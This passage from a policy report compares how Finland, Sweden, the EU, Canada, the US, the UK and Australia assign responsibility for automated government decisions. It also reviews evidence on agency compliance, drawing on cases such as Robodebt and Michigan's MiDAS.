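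For example, an office that awards study grants could use software to check an applicant's age, enrolment and income against public registers. But students who have fallen behind might be allowed to keep the grant if they have a good reason, such as illness. The office could let the software decide for students who are on schedule and send the others to an official. Or an official could read the doctor's letter, record a finding and let the software calculate and issue the grant.

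The boundary is not entirely firm, because the government's explanatory memorandum also allows automation where the law leaves room for interpretation, provided the authority has a well-established practice of deciding that type of case in the same way. This is reasonable if the practice is sound, but the Dutch all-or-nothing rule was unsound even though it was well established and would have been very easy to program.

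Parliament tightened the wording on this point. Bill HE 145/2022 would have required only that the authority conclude in advance that a matter needed no individual consideration, but the adopted text requires that the matter actually need none. An agency that misjudges a whole class of cases presumably can't defend itself by showing that it assessed them in advance.

The software must also follow "processing rules", which the law defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. According to Hallintovaliokunta, this in practice excludes learning systems. Robodebt would have met this requirement, because people wrote its averaging rule.

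The new rules do not restrict AI that assists an official. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software sometimes drafts a decision that an officer then checks and finalises, and the office does not count this as automated decision-making. A fraud model that ranks housing claims for investigators would not need a deployment decision, nor would the Dutch risk model have needed one, although data protection and equality law would still apply to both. An agency can therefore avoid the new duties by having a clerk approve each result, the same loophole that Green found in bans on solely automated decisions.

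### What an authority must settle before and after the start

The duties to organise and document are in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), which added a chapter to the Information Management Act. Before starting, an authority has to take these steps:

1. **Divide the tasks.** The authority documents which people are responsible for which of the chapter's duties.
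2. **Document the processing rules.** The documents must be clear and complete enough to demonstrate that the rules are lawful. In particular, they must show how the procedure avoids discrimination, how it establishes the facts and hears the person concerned, and how it gives reasons or why it may omit them.
3. **Approve the documents.** Each one carries a date and the approver's name. The approver's job is to check that the content is lawful.
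4. **Check the procedure.** The authority makes sure that the software does what the documents describe, and records how it did so. It names a person responsible for this quality assurance. It must check again whenever it changes the procedure.
5. **Make a deployment decision.** This states the legal grounds, the documents behind it, the date of the decision, the planned start date, who made it, and where the public can ask for more information.
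6. **Publish it.** The current deployment decision goes on the authority's website, along with information on how the procedure works and on people's rights.

Once the system is running, the authority must monitor the quality of its decisions and manage the risks. If the authority finds an error that could affect a decision's content, it must act without delay and document the error, its effects and the correction. It must also name a person responsible for this work. For at least five years after each decision, it must be able to show which rules the software applied and at which stages a person took part.

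A change that affects the legal conditions for automation, such as a different way of hearing claimants, requires a new deployment decision. An annual index adjustment would not require one. Employees of public bodies who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability as civil servants while they perform these duties, except that a court cannot remove them from office.

The person affected gets a notice that software decided the matter and a reference to the deployment decision. An ordinary decision must name a contact person, but this notice does not have to. A private individual must also be able to ask the same authority, or one that shares responsibility for the data, to reconsider the whole decision free of charge. Software generally may not decide these requests, so a human reviews the case. An authority can leave out this right to reconsideration only if the software grants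 what the person asked for and nobody else is a party to the case.

The right to a review has to come from another statute. If no statute provides one, the authority may not automate decisions that go against people. This gives an agency that wants the savings from automation a reason to support the right of review.

Finnish law requires an authority to name the people responsible for quality assurance and for monitoring, but it doesn't expressly give either person the power to stop the system, a budget, or a right to information from the supplier. The head of investigations at the benefits agency could hold one of these posts and still be unable to do the job. A good authority would add these provisions to the documented division of tasks, where the law leaves room for them.

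### What parliament removed from the bill

The Constitutional Law Committee had few complaints about the rules on which decisions software may make. It was much more critical of the proposed information management duties, which it said did not make clear who would be responsible. Parliament had to clarify these duties before it could pass them as an ordinary law. The committee also thought parts of the bill were too technical and detailed. In response, the Administration Committee simplified the text and cut several duties.

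| Bill HE 145/2022 | The law as adopted |
|---|---|
| The authority must test the procedure with suitable methods and data | The authority must ensure quality by whatever means it considers suitable |
| The Information Management Board has the task of assessing deployment decisions | No such task, though the board can issue recommendations |
| Private contractors who help with tests and technical repairs carry officials' criminal liability | No such provision, because the authority must check the work itself |
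| Approved documents carry version numbers | They carry a date and the approver's name |
| Existing systems have 12 months to comply | They have 18 months |

The loss of the testing duty matters more than the loss of version numbers. The government had justified the duty with several cases in which an authority put an unfinished system into use and service was poor or slow as a result. Most Finnish authorities probably test their software, since they must record how they ensured its quality and an official could face questions about that record. But a careless authority can now choose a weaker check, and the law doesn't require it to publish the results.

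Without an assessment by the board, the first outsider to examine a deployment decision may well be a claimant with a complaint, or the Ombudsman after harm has occurred. The law also has no equivalent of the public approval in Green's proposal. *Empowering Citizens*, a University of Helsinki article republished by India Education Diary, describes a study by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the statements submitted while the law was in preparation. It criticises efforts to digitalise the administration for overlooking ordinary citizens and making them the quality controllers. The criticism fairly describes a safeguard that works only if the person notices a mistake and asks for a review.

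### One deployment decision

KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) is an example of the deployment decision that the procedure produces. The KEHA Centre, an agency that develops systems for Finland's employment services, made the decision on 14 October 2024. The decision covers the statements that jobseekers receive when they start or end a job search. Kela or an unemployment fund relies on these statements when deciding whether to pay benefits.

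Most of the document explains why the procedure is lawful. The Centre uses only rule-based logic, with no learning techniques. It sends cases to an official if they need individual consideration, for example when a jobseeker responds to a hearing in their own words. An official may also handle a case if the jobseeker's declaration doesn't match information the authorities already have, whereas Robodebt's software turned unexplained mismatches into debts.

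The decision names two responsible officials. Matias Vainio, a head of unit, presented the matter, and Jaakko Westerlund, a department director, approved it. The Centre has also appointed people to ensure quality, monitor results and handle errors, but the decision does not name them. It lists three groups of supporting documents, on the processing rules, quality assurance, and quality control with error handling. To find out who approved the rules, a member of the public would have to request them under the general constitutional right of access to official documents.

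The evidence is less detailed than the legal reasoning. The Centre says the procedure was thoroughly tested, but gives no number of test cases, error rate or comparison with statements written by officials. The English version also lacks a planned start date and a contact point, which the law requires.

Human review is available indirectly. A jobseeker cannot formally appeal against a statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it or challenge the benefit decision based on it, first before the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then before the Insurance Court. The deployment decision cannot be appealed, so someone who thinks a processing rule is unlawful has to wait until the rule affects a case.

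Even with these weaknesses, the decision would make an inquiry easier because it records a date, a legal interpretation and the director who accepted both. In the Netherlands, parliamentary committees had to reconstruct such facts years later from memos and testimony.

### Sweden's single provision

Sweden covers automated decisions in one provision of its Administration Act, in force since 1 July 2018. It allows one official to make a decision alone, several to make it together, or the authority to make it by an automated procedure. It does not require anyone to document processing rules or make a deployment decision, and it does not limit automation to routine matters.

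Swedish authorities are subject to other law, including data protection law, but they can rely on a clear legal power to automate without first settling who is responsible for the software. Daly worries that hard law can age badly, which favours the Swedish approach because its provision can cover a learned model as easily as a hand-coded rule. Finland's approach gives officials a reason to ask awkward questions before the launch. A good way to test whether those questions reduce harm would be to compare similar benefits in the two countries, counting wrongful decisions and measuring how long authorities took to correct them.

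### Could the threat of punishment hide mistakes?

Hanne Hirvonen, a legal scholar, examined the Finnish bill in light of safety researchers' wariness of punishing individuals. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, argues that prosecuting people for mistakes doesn't prevent the next accident. A trial tends to reduce a complicated event to the fault of one person, usually whoever was closest to it, and others learn to keep quiet. Hirvonen cites research on railways, where a culture of blame made frontline staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors, and on medicine, where the risk of a lawsuit limits open discussion of errors.

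Under the Finnish rules, when an official finds an error in the software, the authority must document the error and its effects. Parliament's Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) notes that this record is meant partly to help assign responsibility to the right official. The official who finds an error may also have made it, and would then be recording evidence against themselves.

An error in a processing rule is also easier to conceal than a railway accident. If a rule underpays thousands of families by €10 a month, few of them will notice, and perhaps only the person who wrote the rule will understand why. The agency then depends heavily on that person's willingness to report the error.

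A just culture tries to keep accountability without discouraging reports, so staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but still face consequences for serious negligence. Dekker and Hugh Breakey describe this as a move from retributive to restorative justice, in which people account for an error by helping to repair the harm and prevent the error from happening again.

EU Regulation 376/2014 puts this idea into law for civil aviation. It requires people in the industry to report safety occurrences, and protects employees and contractors from unfavourable treatment because of what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe and obvious disregard of a clear risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. For example, it covers a pilot who reports misreading an instrument, but not one who knowingly flew an unsafe aircraft. It also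 does not free anyone from their normal duties.

Hirvonen sees reasons for Finland to keep personal responsibility. Officials exercise power over people who usually can't go elsewhere, and the duty to answer for that power is part of what makes it legitimate. Efficiency is not a good enough reason to weaken that duty. Clear duties can also protect officials, because nobody can fairly blame a tester for someone else's task. In Hirvonen's view, personal responsibility is compatible with a just culture if only serious acts lead to criminal liability, and lawmakers could adjust the threshold if necessary.

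This compromise is convincing, but an anxious official may not think about the threshold when deciding whether to report an error, and doesn't know how a prosecutor will later classify it. Explicit protection for people who report their own errors, as in aviation, would probably do more to encourage them, but the 2023 amendments contain none. We don't know whether Finnish officials hide mistakes in automated systems, and the evidence from railways and hospitals only makes it plausible.

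### Should the organisation answer instead?

Arjan Widlak and colleagues argue instead that public organisations should carry responsibility for their decisions and not pass it on to individual civil servants. The problem of many hands supports this view. A wrong decision might result from an ambiguous statute, a programmer's shortcut, outdated register data and a manager's deadline, none of which would have caused it alone. The organisation can also pay compensation, hire testers and change the deadline, whereas an official who signed a document four years ago may have neither money nor influence, and may have left.

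Hirvonen points out that Finland has few collective forms of official accountability, although public bodies can be liable for damages, and the Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice often criticise the authority itself. Personal responsibility could be mostly symbolic in complex systems, since a prosecutor would struggle to prove that one person's act caused the harm. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on organisations.

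But an organisation acts only through people, and some of them can benefit greatly from a decision that taxpayers pay for. After Robodebt, taxpayers funded the settlement and few officials faced consequences. It makes more sense to divide responsibility between the public body and its officials. The public body should compensate people without their having to identify a guilty official. Named officials should have defined duties and explain how they performed them. Only those who ignored a serious risk or misled others about it should be punished. Section 118 already allows compensation from the public body, so Finland could adopt this division without giving up personal responsibility.

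### Since the transition period

Finnish law requires responsibility to be settled before an automated system starts, but it made an exception for systems already in use, including those for tax and benefits. Authorities had until 31 October 2024 to bring these systems into compliance and could keep them running in the meantime.

More agencies now issue deployment decisions. The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) reports in *Automated decision-making* that it makes a separate one for each type of matter, and the Patent and Registration Office publishes its decisions in Finnish and Swedish. In May 2026 Traficom, the transport and communications agency, still promised on its English website to issue deployment decisions "within the transition period", which had ended a year and a half earlier. Perhaps nobody had updated the translation, but English-speaking drivers could not find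 out there who had approved the software.

The ban on automated reviews already has exceptions. In a bill on taxes and customs, the Finnish Government proposed letting software handle some review requests at the Tax Administration if the general conditions for automation were met. Finnish Customs has started automating some reviews under the Customs Act, though it does not use automated decisions to impose sanctions. In these cases, asking for a review no longer guarantees that a person will look at the matter straight away.

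Parliament's Administration Committee wanted the government to monitor how the law worked, but no public evaluation seems to have appeared by late 2026. The deployment decisions show that authorities have named the people responsible and written down their reasoning, but not whether software now makes fewer mistakes or authorities correct them sooner.

Demokraatti's *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (2026) covers a report by the think tank Demos Helsinki, which found that AI and automation speed up routine public sector work but also create new tasks and expenses, and had not brought quick savings. The report concerns automation in general, so it doesn't show how much of the extra work comes from the 2023 duties.

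### Proposals to admit AI

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government promised in its programme to let authorities make automated decisions with AI. On 10 December 2025 the Ministry of Justice set up a preliminary study of the legal conditions for this (Oikeusministeriö, *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä*, 2025). The ministry interprets current law as prohibiting decisions by any system that operates more or less autonomously. An interim report is due by the end of 2026. The study runs until the end of 2027, and only then will the ministry assess whether to draft a law. An earlier Ministry of Finance project had found little concrete demand from authorities for AI in decision-making.

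Bills for particular uses are moving faster. One would let a medical device, possibly using AI, assess how urgently a patient needs primary or dental care. According to Demokraatti's *Tekoäly valtaa terveydenhoitoa* (2026), patients could insist on a professional's assessment, and the software would have to pass urgent or unclear cases to a professional, who would still decide on treatment. Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory review council had asked for a closer look at how errors would affect patient safety and legal protection. The council also noted that the draft gave no figures for savings or the cost of supervision.

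Another bill, from the Finnish Government (2026), would change the rules on automated advice from 1 January 2027. The present rules, also from 2023, require an authority to ensure in advance that a chatbot's content is appropriate. In practice the authority must write or at least control the content, which is hard with a language model that writes a new answer each time. The change is meant to promote the use of AI in advice, according to Oikeusministeriö's *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (2026).

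The Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) wants to go further and change the constitution. According to Demokraatti's *EK* (2026), it argues that the provision on official responsibility needlessly restricts AI, and that managers and organisations should carry more of the responsibility. Authorities have had a general legal basis for automating pre-programmed routine decisions since 2023, although the newspaper's account suggests that even these are prohibited.

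The direct obstacle to learned models is the statutory requirement that people write the processing rules in advance. Parliament could change that requirement without amending the constitution, if the Constitutional Law Committee agreed. Section 118 may not be the main obstacle, because approving a model is an official act, just like approving a rule, and a director can answer for accepting a known error rate.

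Approving a model still differs from approving a rule. A correct rule applied to correct data always gives a lawful result, but an official who approves a model with a 1% error rate knows that about 1,000 of every 100,000 decisions will be wrong. Officials make mistakes too, perhaps more of them, but nobody formally accepts those mistakes in advance. Finnish law would have to establish whether an official can lawfully accept a known error rate, and for which kinds of decision.

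A case in a small municipality may require an answer to part of this question before the ministry finishes its study. To save money, Humppila, in southern Finland, replaced two director posts, one for administration and one for technical services, with AI, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Humppila korvasi kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä* (2026). EK's Robert Torvelainen praised the municipality's courage in *Humppilan oppitunti*. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reports that Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo opened an inquiry on her own initiative in September 2026. She wants to know which tasks the municipality gives to AI and how it settles responsibility for the results, but she does not suspect misconduct. If Humppila's remaining officials formally make every decision, the 2023 rules require nothing more of them, and much will depend on whether they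 have time to read the decisions they sign.

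## What do other governments require before deployment?

A Finnish authority needs a deployment decision for a hand-coded rule that calculates a grant, but not for a learned model that flags people for an official to investigate. The European Union, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia use other criteria to decide which systems their requirements cover. They also differ on whom an agency must name, what it must write down, who approves the system, what can stop a launch and who is exempt. The benefits agency's housing fraud model is a good test for all five, because a narrow rule would not cover a model when investigators formally decide every case.

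### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation is the older of the two main EU laws. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that the regulation expanded an earlier directive's protections against automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them just as seriously. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly depend on the third exception.

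In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exception that the word "solely" seems to create. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to the benefits agency if its investigators stopped payments whenever the model gave a high score. It probably would not apply if they only opened a file and kept paying.

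The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses outright and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The fraud model would probably count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

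Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements are close to what safety engineers ask of a controller, and they go well beyond the ability to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

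Article 26 covers the deployer. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support, which Finnish law does not expressly require. It must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
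- tell people when high-risk AI makes decisions about them or helps someone make them.

A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. The assessment describes the process the AI will serve, how long and how often the agency will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The agency sends the results to a market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve them, so an agency can identify a serious risk, describe a weak remedy and go ahead. For most listed uses, the provider also checks its own system against the Act.

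None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. For now, an EU agency that buys a fraud model must follow the bans and data protection law, which requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data.

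The Act exempts defence and national security. It also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. A listed system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as a fraud model does.

### Canada

Canada's safeguards depend on a score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes into production. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, can name "any other person" instead. A November 2024 draft on GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive* would sensibly limit that choice to senior officials, since a junior official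 would lack the authority to carry out the duty.

The assessment is an online questionnaire. Its weighted questions cover the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and likely impact, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The score, as a percentage of the points available, puts the project in one of four levels. The 2023 text of the directive attaches these requirements to them:

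| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
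| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Each level covers a band of 25 points, so a project that scores 50% is Level II and one that scores 51% is Level III. That one point determines whether software can refuse a claim by itself and whether the deputy head has to approve the system. The team that answers the questions usually wants the system, so it has a reason to give answers that keep the score low. Two rules limit this temptation. The department must publish the results, and carrying out the safeguards required at a level does not lower the project's level, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains.

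The directive covers systems that help officials make decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and places any score or summary that an officer sees while making such a decision within the directive's scope. The fraud model and a language model that summarised claimants' files would therefore both need an assessment. A pilot would also need one if its outputs affected real people.

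Software that follows rules written by people also counts if it replaces judgement, but software that only calculates, or applies criteria set out in law, does not. Robodebt would have counted, because no law required averaging and the software replaced an officer's judgement of what someone had earned. But its managers would have been the first to decide whether it counted, and they might have called averaging a calculation.

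The directive also requires the government to keep the right to test any proprietary software a department uses, and to let outside auditors test it. The head of investigations would need that right if the fraud model's supplier refused to explain a change in the scores.

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, so the agency's systems for choosing which taxpayers to audit are exempt. It also excludes the armed forces, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly. A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for Canadian organisations, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. It adds that the national AI strategy of June 2026 ruled out a general AI act, so the directive will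 probably remain the main federal instrument.

### The United States

Most American federal requirements come from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued it to replace a Biden administration memorandum. It is mostly about using more AI, and directs agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers and share code.

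The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI. This means AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights or safety. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for adverse effects
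- adequate training for the people who use the system
- fail-safes that limit harm
- a consistent way to appeal
- a way for users to give feedback.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these in place. Each agency must have a plan to suspend any high-impact system that performs badly until it complies, and must stop using the system for good if nobody can reduce the risks properly. These rules on when to switch a system off are clearer than anything in Finnish law.

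Each agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer. Agency heads can let other officials accept a system's risks, so a specific person should be answerable for the choice. The Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice for one system if complying would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The US National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to National Law Review. But the memorandum also describes the Chief AI Officer as a champion of the agency's AI goals, which makes the officer a poor choice to decide when safeguards can be dropped. Under Laux's principle that one institution should not hold every power, someone else would decide on waivers.

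Whether the minimum practices apply to the fraud model depends largely on the words "principal basis". An agency could argue that investigators rely on what they find in the file and use the score only to choose which file to open. If that argument succeeds, none of the practices applies, although the score still determines which 5,000 households go through an investigation.

M-25-21 excludes national security systems, and its definition of AI leaves out software that runs only on human-written rules. It also does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes. A federal memorandum like it would not have applied to MiDAS, a Michigan unemployment fraud system that treated discrepancies in people's data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically found against them. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, reports that the system had a 93% error rate and falsely accused more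 than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state had laid off unemployment agency staff to save money. It did not agree to have people review the system's automated findings until a 2017 settlement.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has recently made it easier to automate decisions. It kept Article 22 of the EU's GDPR after Brexit, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says the Act amends the country's data protection law but does not replace it.

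Under the new rules, an organisation can generally take significant decisions by software alone if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The government calls the new rules a "more permissive framework", according to the law firm Wiggin.

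A right of challenge comes after the decision, so most of the burden falls on the person affected, as it did on families in HMRC's Child Benefit scheme.

The safeguards apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so they should at least cover an agency whose clerks approve everything. They probably would not cover an agency whose investigators read every file, whatever the model's error rate. But Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* predicts that meaningful involvement will become harder to prove as systems grow more complex.

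Since 2024, the government's transparency standard for algorithmic tools has also required central departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record gives the senior responsible owner's role, the supplier's name, how people review the tool's output, what training they get and how to appeal. This is a good list of what an agency ought to have settled. But the requirement is policy, not statute, it doesn't cover local councils, and no outside body has to approve the record before the tool goes live.

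The UK has no general AI law. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) counts more than 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion. He proposes an assessment before each deployment, a new authorisation whenever an agency finds a new purpose for a system, and sunset clauses under which permission for high-risk systems would lapse unless renewed. Requiring a new authorisation for each purpose would have been useful in the Netherlands, where staff kept finding new uses for the childcare risk scores.

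### Australia

Australia has few constitutional protections for individuals and no equivalent of Article 22. Ng describes people there as completely reliant on ordinary administrative law, which sometimes assigns responsibility to a person through a legal fiction. For example, the Social Security (Administration) Act, which was in force throughout Robodebt, lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions and treats each decision as the head's own. This makes the head responsible on paper, but the Act does nothing to ensure that the head understands the program.

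Australia's federal *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, from the Digital Transformation Agency, took effect in September 2024. Agencies had 90 days to designate accountable officials and six months to publish a statement on how they used AI. A second version, in force since December 2025, also calls for an accountable owner for each significant use of AI, an internal register of these uses and an impact assessment. It puts the riskiest uses under a senior executive or a governance board. Agencies are phasing these duties in. The defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

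Naming an owner for each use is better than naming one official for a whole department, who might answer for dozens of systems and know none of them well. But the register is internal, so a claimant or journalist can't look up who owns the system that flagged a claim.

Robodebt led to separate proposals on automated decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would tell people in plain language about automated decisions, offer a clear path to review, and open their algorithms and business rules to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but the framework still seems to be in preparation.

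A smaller reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must start to cover automated decision-making. The law firm Maddocks (2026) warns federal agencies that working out what to disclose may be complex. The duty includes programs that substantially help an official decide, so a privacy policy would probably have to mention the fraud model. This will help people who want to know whether software played a part in a decision. It would have done little against Robodebt, because recipients already knew that a computer had produced their debts.

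### The five regimes side by side

| | Who must be named | What must be written down | Who approves | What blocks deployment | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (high-risk AI, mostly from December 2027) | Overseers with training and authority | Fundamental rights assessment, logs | Nobody outside the agency, for most uses | A banned use, or a missing assessment or registration | Defence, national security, purely hand-written rules |
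| Canada | Assistant deputy minister or a substitute | Published impact assessment, expert review from Level II | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | A missing assessment, review or approval | Tax agency, armed forces, national security systems, unchanged older systems |
| US (high-impact AI) | Chief AI Officer, and whoever accepts the risk | Impact assessment, inventory entry | An official within the agency | A missing minimum practice, unless waived | National security systems, state governments, purely hand-written rules |
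| UK | Senior responsible owner, by role | Data protection assessment, transparency record | Usually nobody outside the department | Little beyond general law | Local councils and national security, from the records |
| Australia | Accountable official, and an owner for each significant use | Public statement, internal register, impact assessment | Senior executive or board for the riskiest uses | Little beyond general law | Defence, intelligence agencies, state governments |

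Only Canada routinely sends its riskiest systems outside the department that wants them, to the Treasury Board. The Board is a committee of ministers, so this is the closest any of the five comes to Green's democratic approval. It is still not very close, because ministers meet in private, and Robodebt also passed through a Cabinet committee. The published assessment and the expert review are at least as valuable, because outsiders can use them to check the ministers' decision.

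How a government defines the systems it regulates matters as much as the duties it imposes. Governments that regulate "AI" tend to leave out systems that follow hand-written rules, such as Robodebt. Canada instead asks whether software assists or replaces a person's judgement. This test suits public administration better because it covers both simple rules and machine-learning models, and it still applies when the technology changes.

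The duties also differ in who can enforce them. A claimant can complain to a regulator or go to court over a breach of EU or UK data protection law. The American memorandum creates no rights for the public. Canada's directive leaves enforcement to the government, through any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate. A department that ignores the directive does not have to answer to the person it harmed, though a court can still review the decision on other grounds.

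None of the five clearly requires a pre-launch test of how well officials and the algorithm work together, which Green thinks matters most. The benefits agency could meet the requirements of all five without knowing how many of the model's mistakes its investigators catch.

### Whether agencies comply

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions between November 2023 and September 2025. Only 18% of them required agencies to disclose their algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any policy area in the index. Across all policy areas, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had a framework.

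Even 55% probably overstates how far governments follow their own rules, because a training course can count as implementation. Workshops on responsible AI are useful, but they don't give anyone the power to stop an agency. Courses and workshops were found in 70 countries, while independent oversight bodies were found in only 28.

The index also shows why rules and compliance need to be measured separately. It records 76 cases in which countries gained enforceable protections since the first edition, and attributes 51 of them mainly to the AI Act. EU countries received credit for binding rules in areas such as human oversight and impact assessment, although the high-risk duties had not started when the data ended and have since been postponed. On government use of AI, Canada scores 71 out of 100, the UK 65, the US 62 and Australia 54. Scores within the EU vary widely, with France at 78 and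 Croatia at 22. These scores combine policies with wider conditions such as access to public information, so they do not show how many agencies complete their assessments. The index also lists all four non-EU countries among the governments for which there is credible evidence of AI use that poses unacceptable risks.

Reports from auditors and parliamentary committees are better evidence of what agencies actually do. In the UK, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 transparency records on the government's website in January 2025, about a year after the records became mandatory for departments. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the tax office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective, and that most of its models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which the tax office itself required.

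Canada's public AI register is separate from its impact assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) treats the assessment as a check before deployment and the register as disclosure of systems that departments are developing or already using. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, the register focuses on technical capability and efficiency and contains little about training or human judgement. A reader could learn from it that a department has a system, but not whether anyone is fit to oversee it.

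The American evidence is the most detailed because agencies must publish inventories of their AI. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared three years of inventories, during which the number of entries grew from 710 to 3,611. The entries had no lasting public identifiers, so the team matched systems by title and description, linking 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025.

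The 2024 inventory listed 272 of these as affecting rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of them, about one in six, were not in the high-impact category that had replaced the old labels, so agencies no longer had to report on their assessments, monitoring or appeals. Twenty-eight were listed as "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and 18 of those had none. The other 16 moved to an intermediate category that does require one. All 32 Justice Department entries in the intermediate category used the same sentence, which repeated the definition of high-impact AI and said that the system didn't meet it.

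Some of these changes may be correct. The definition was new, and officials may have decided on review that a tool mattered less than they had thought. But classification was inconsistent. PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in 2025, and the Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact while the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Das and colleagues also found that only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses reported established training for the people operating them. The rest may still have had some, since the Justice Department reported training in progress and the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank. The entries that reported training gave no details of what operators learned about interpreting or overruling the AI. The 2025 inventory also dropped a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

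These answers mostly predate the deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by then and compared some of their replies with the inventories. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still being developed and an independent review was unfinished. Two State Department systems had no information about an appeal process. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. Waivers were rare, but an agency has little need for one if it can reclassify a system instead. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category. That may well be right for an office assistant, but it also ended the reporting duties.

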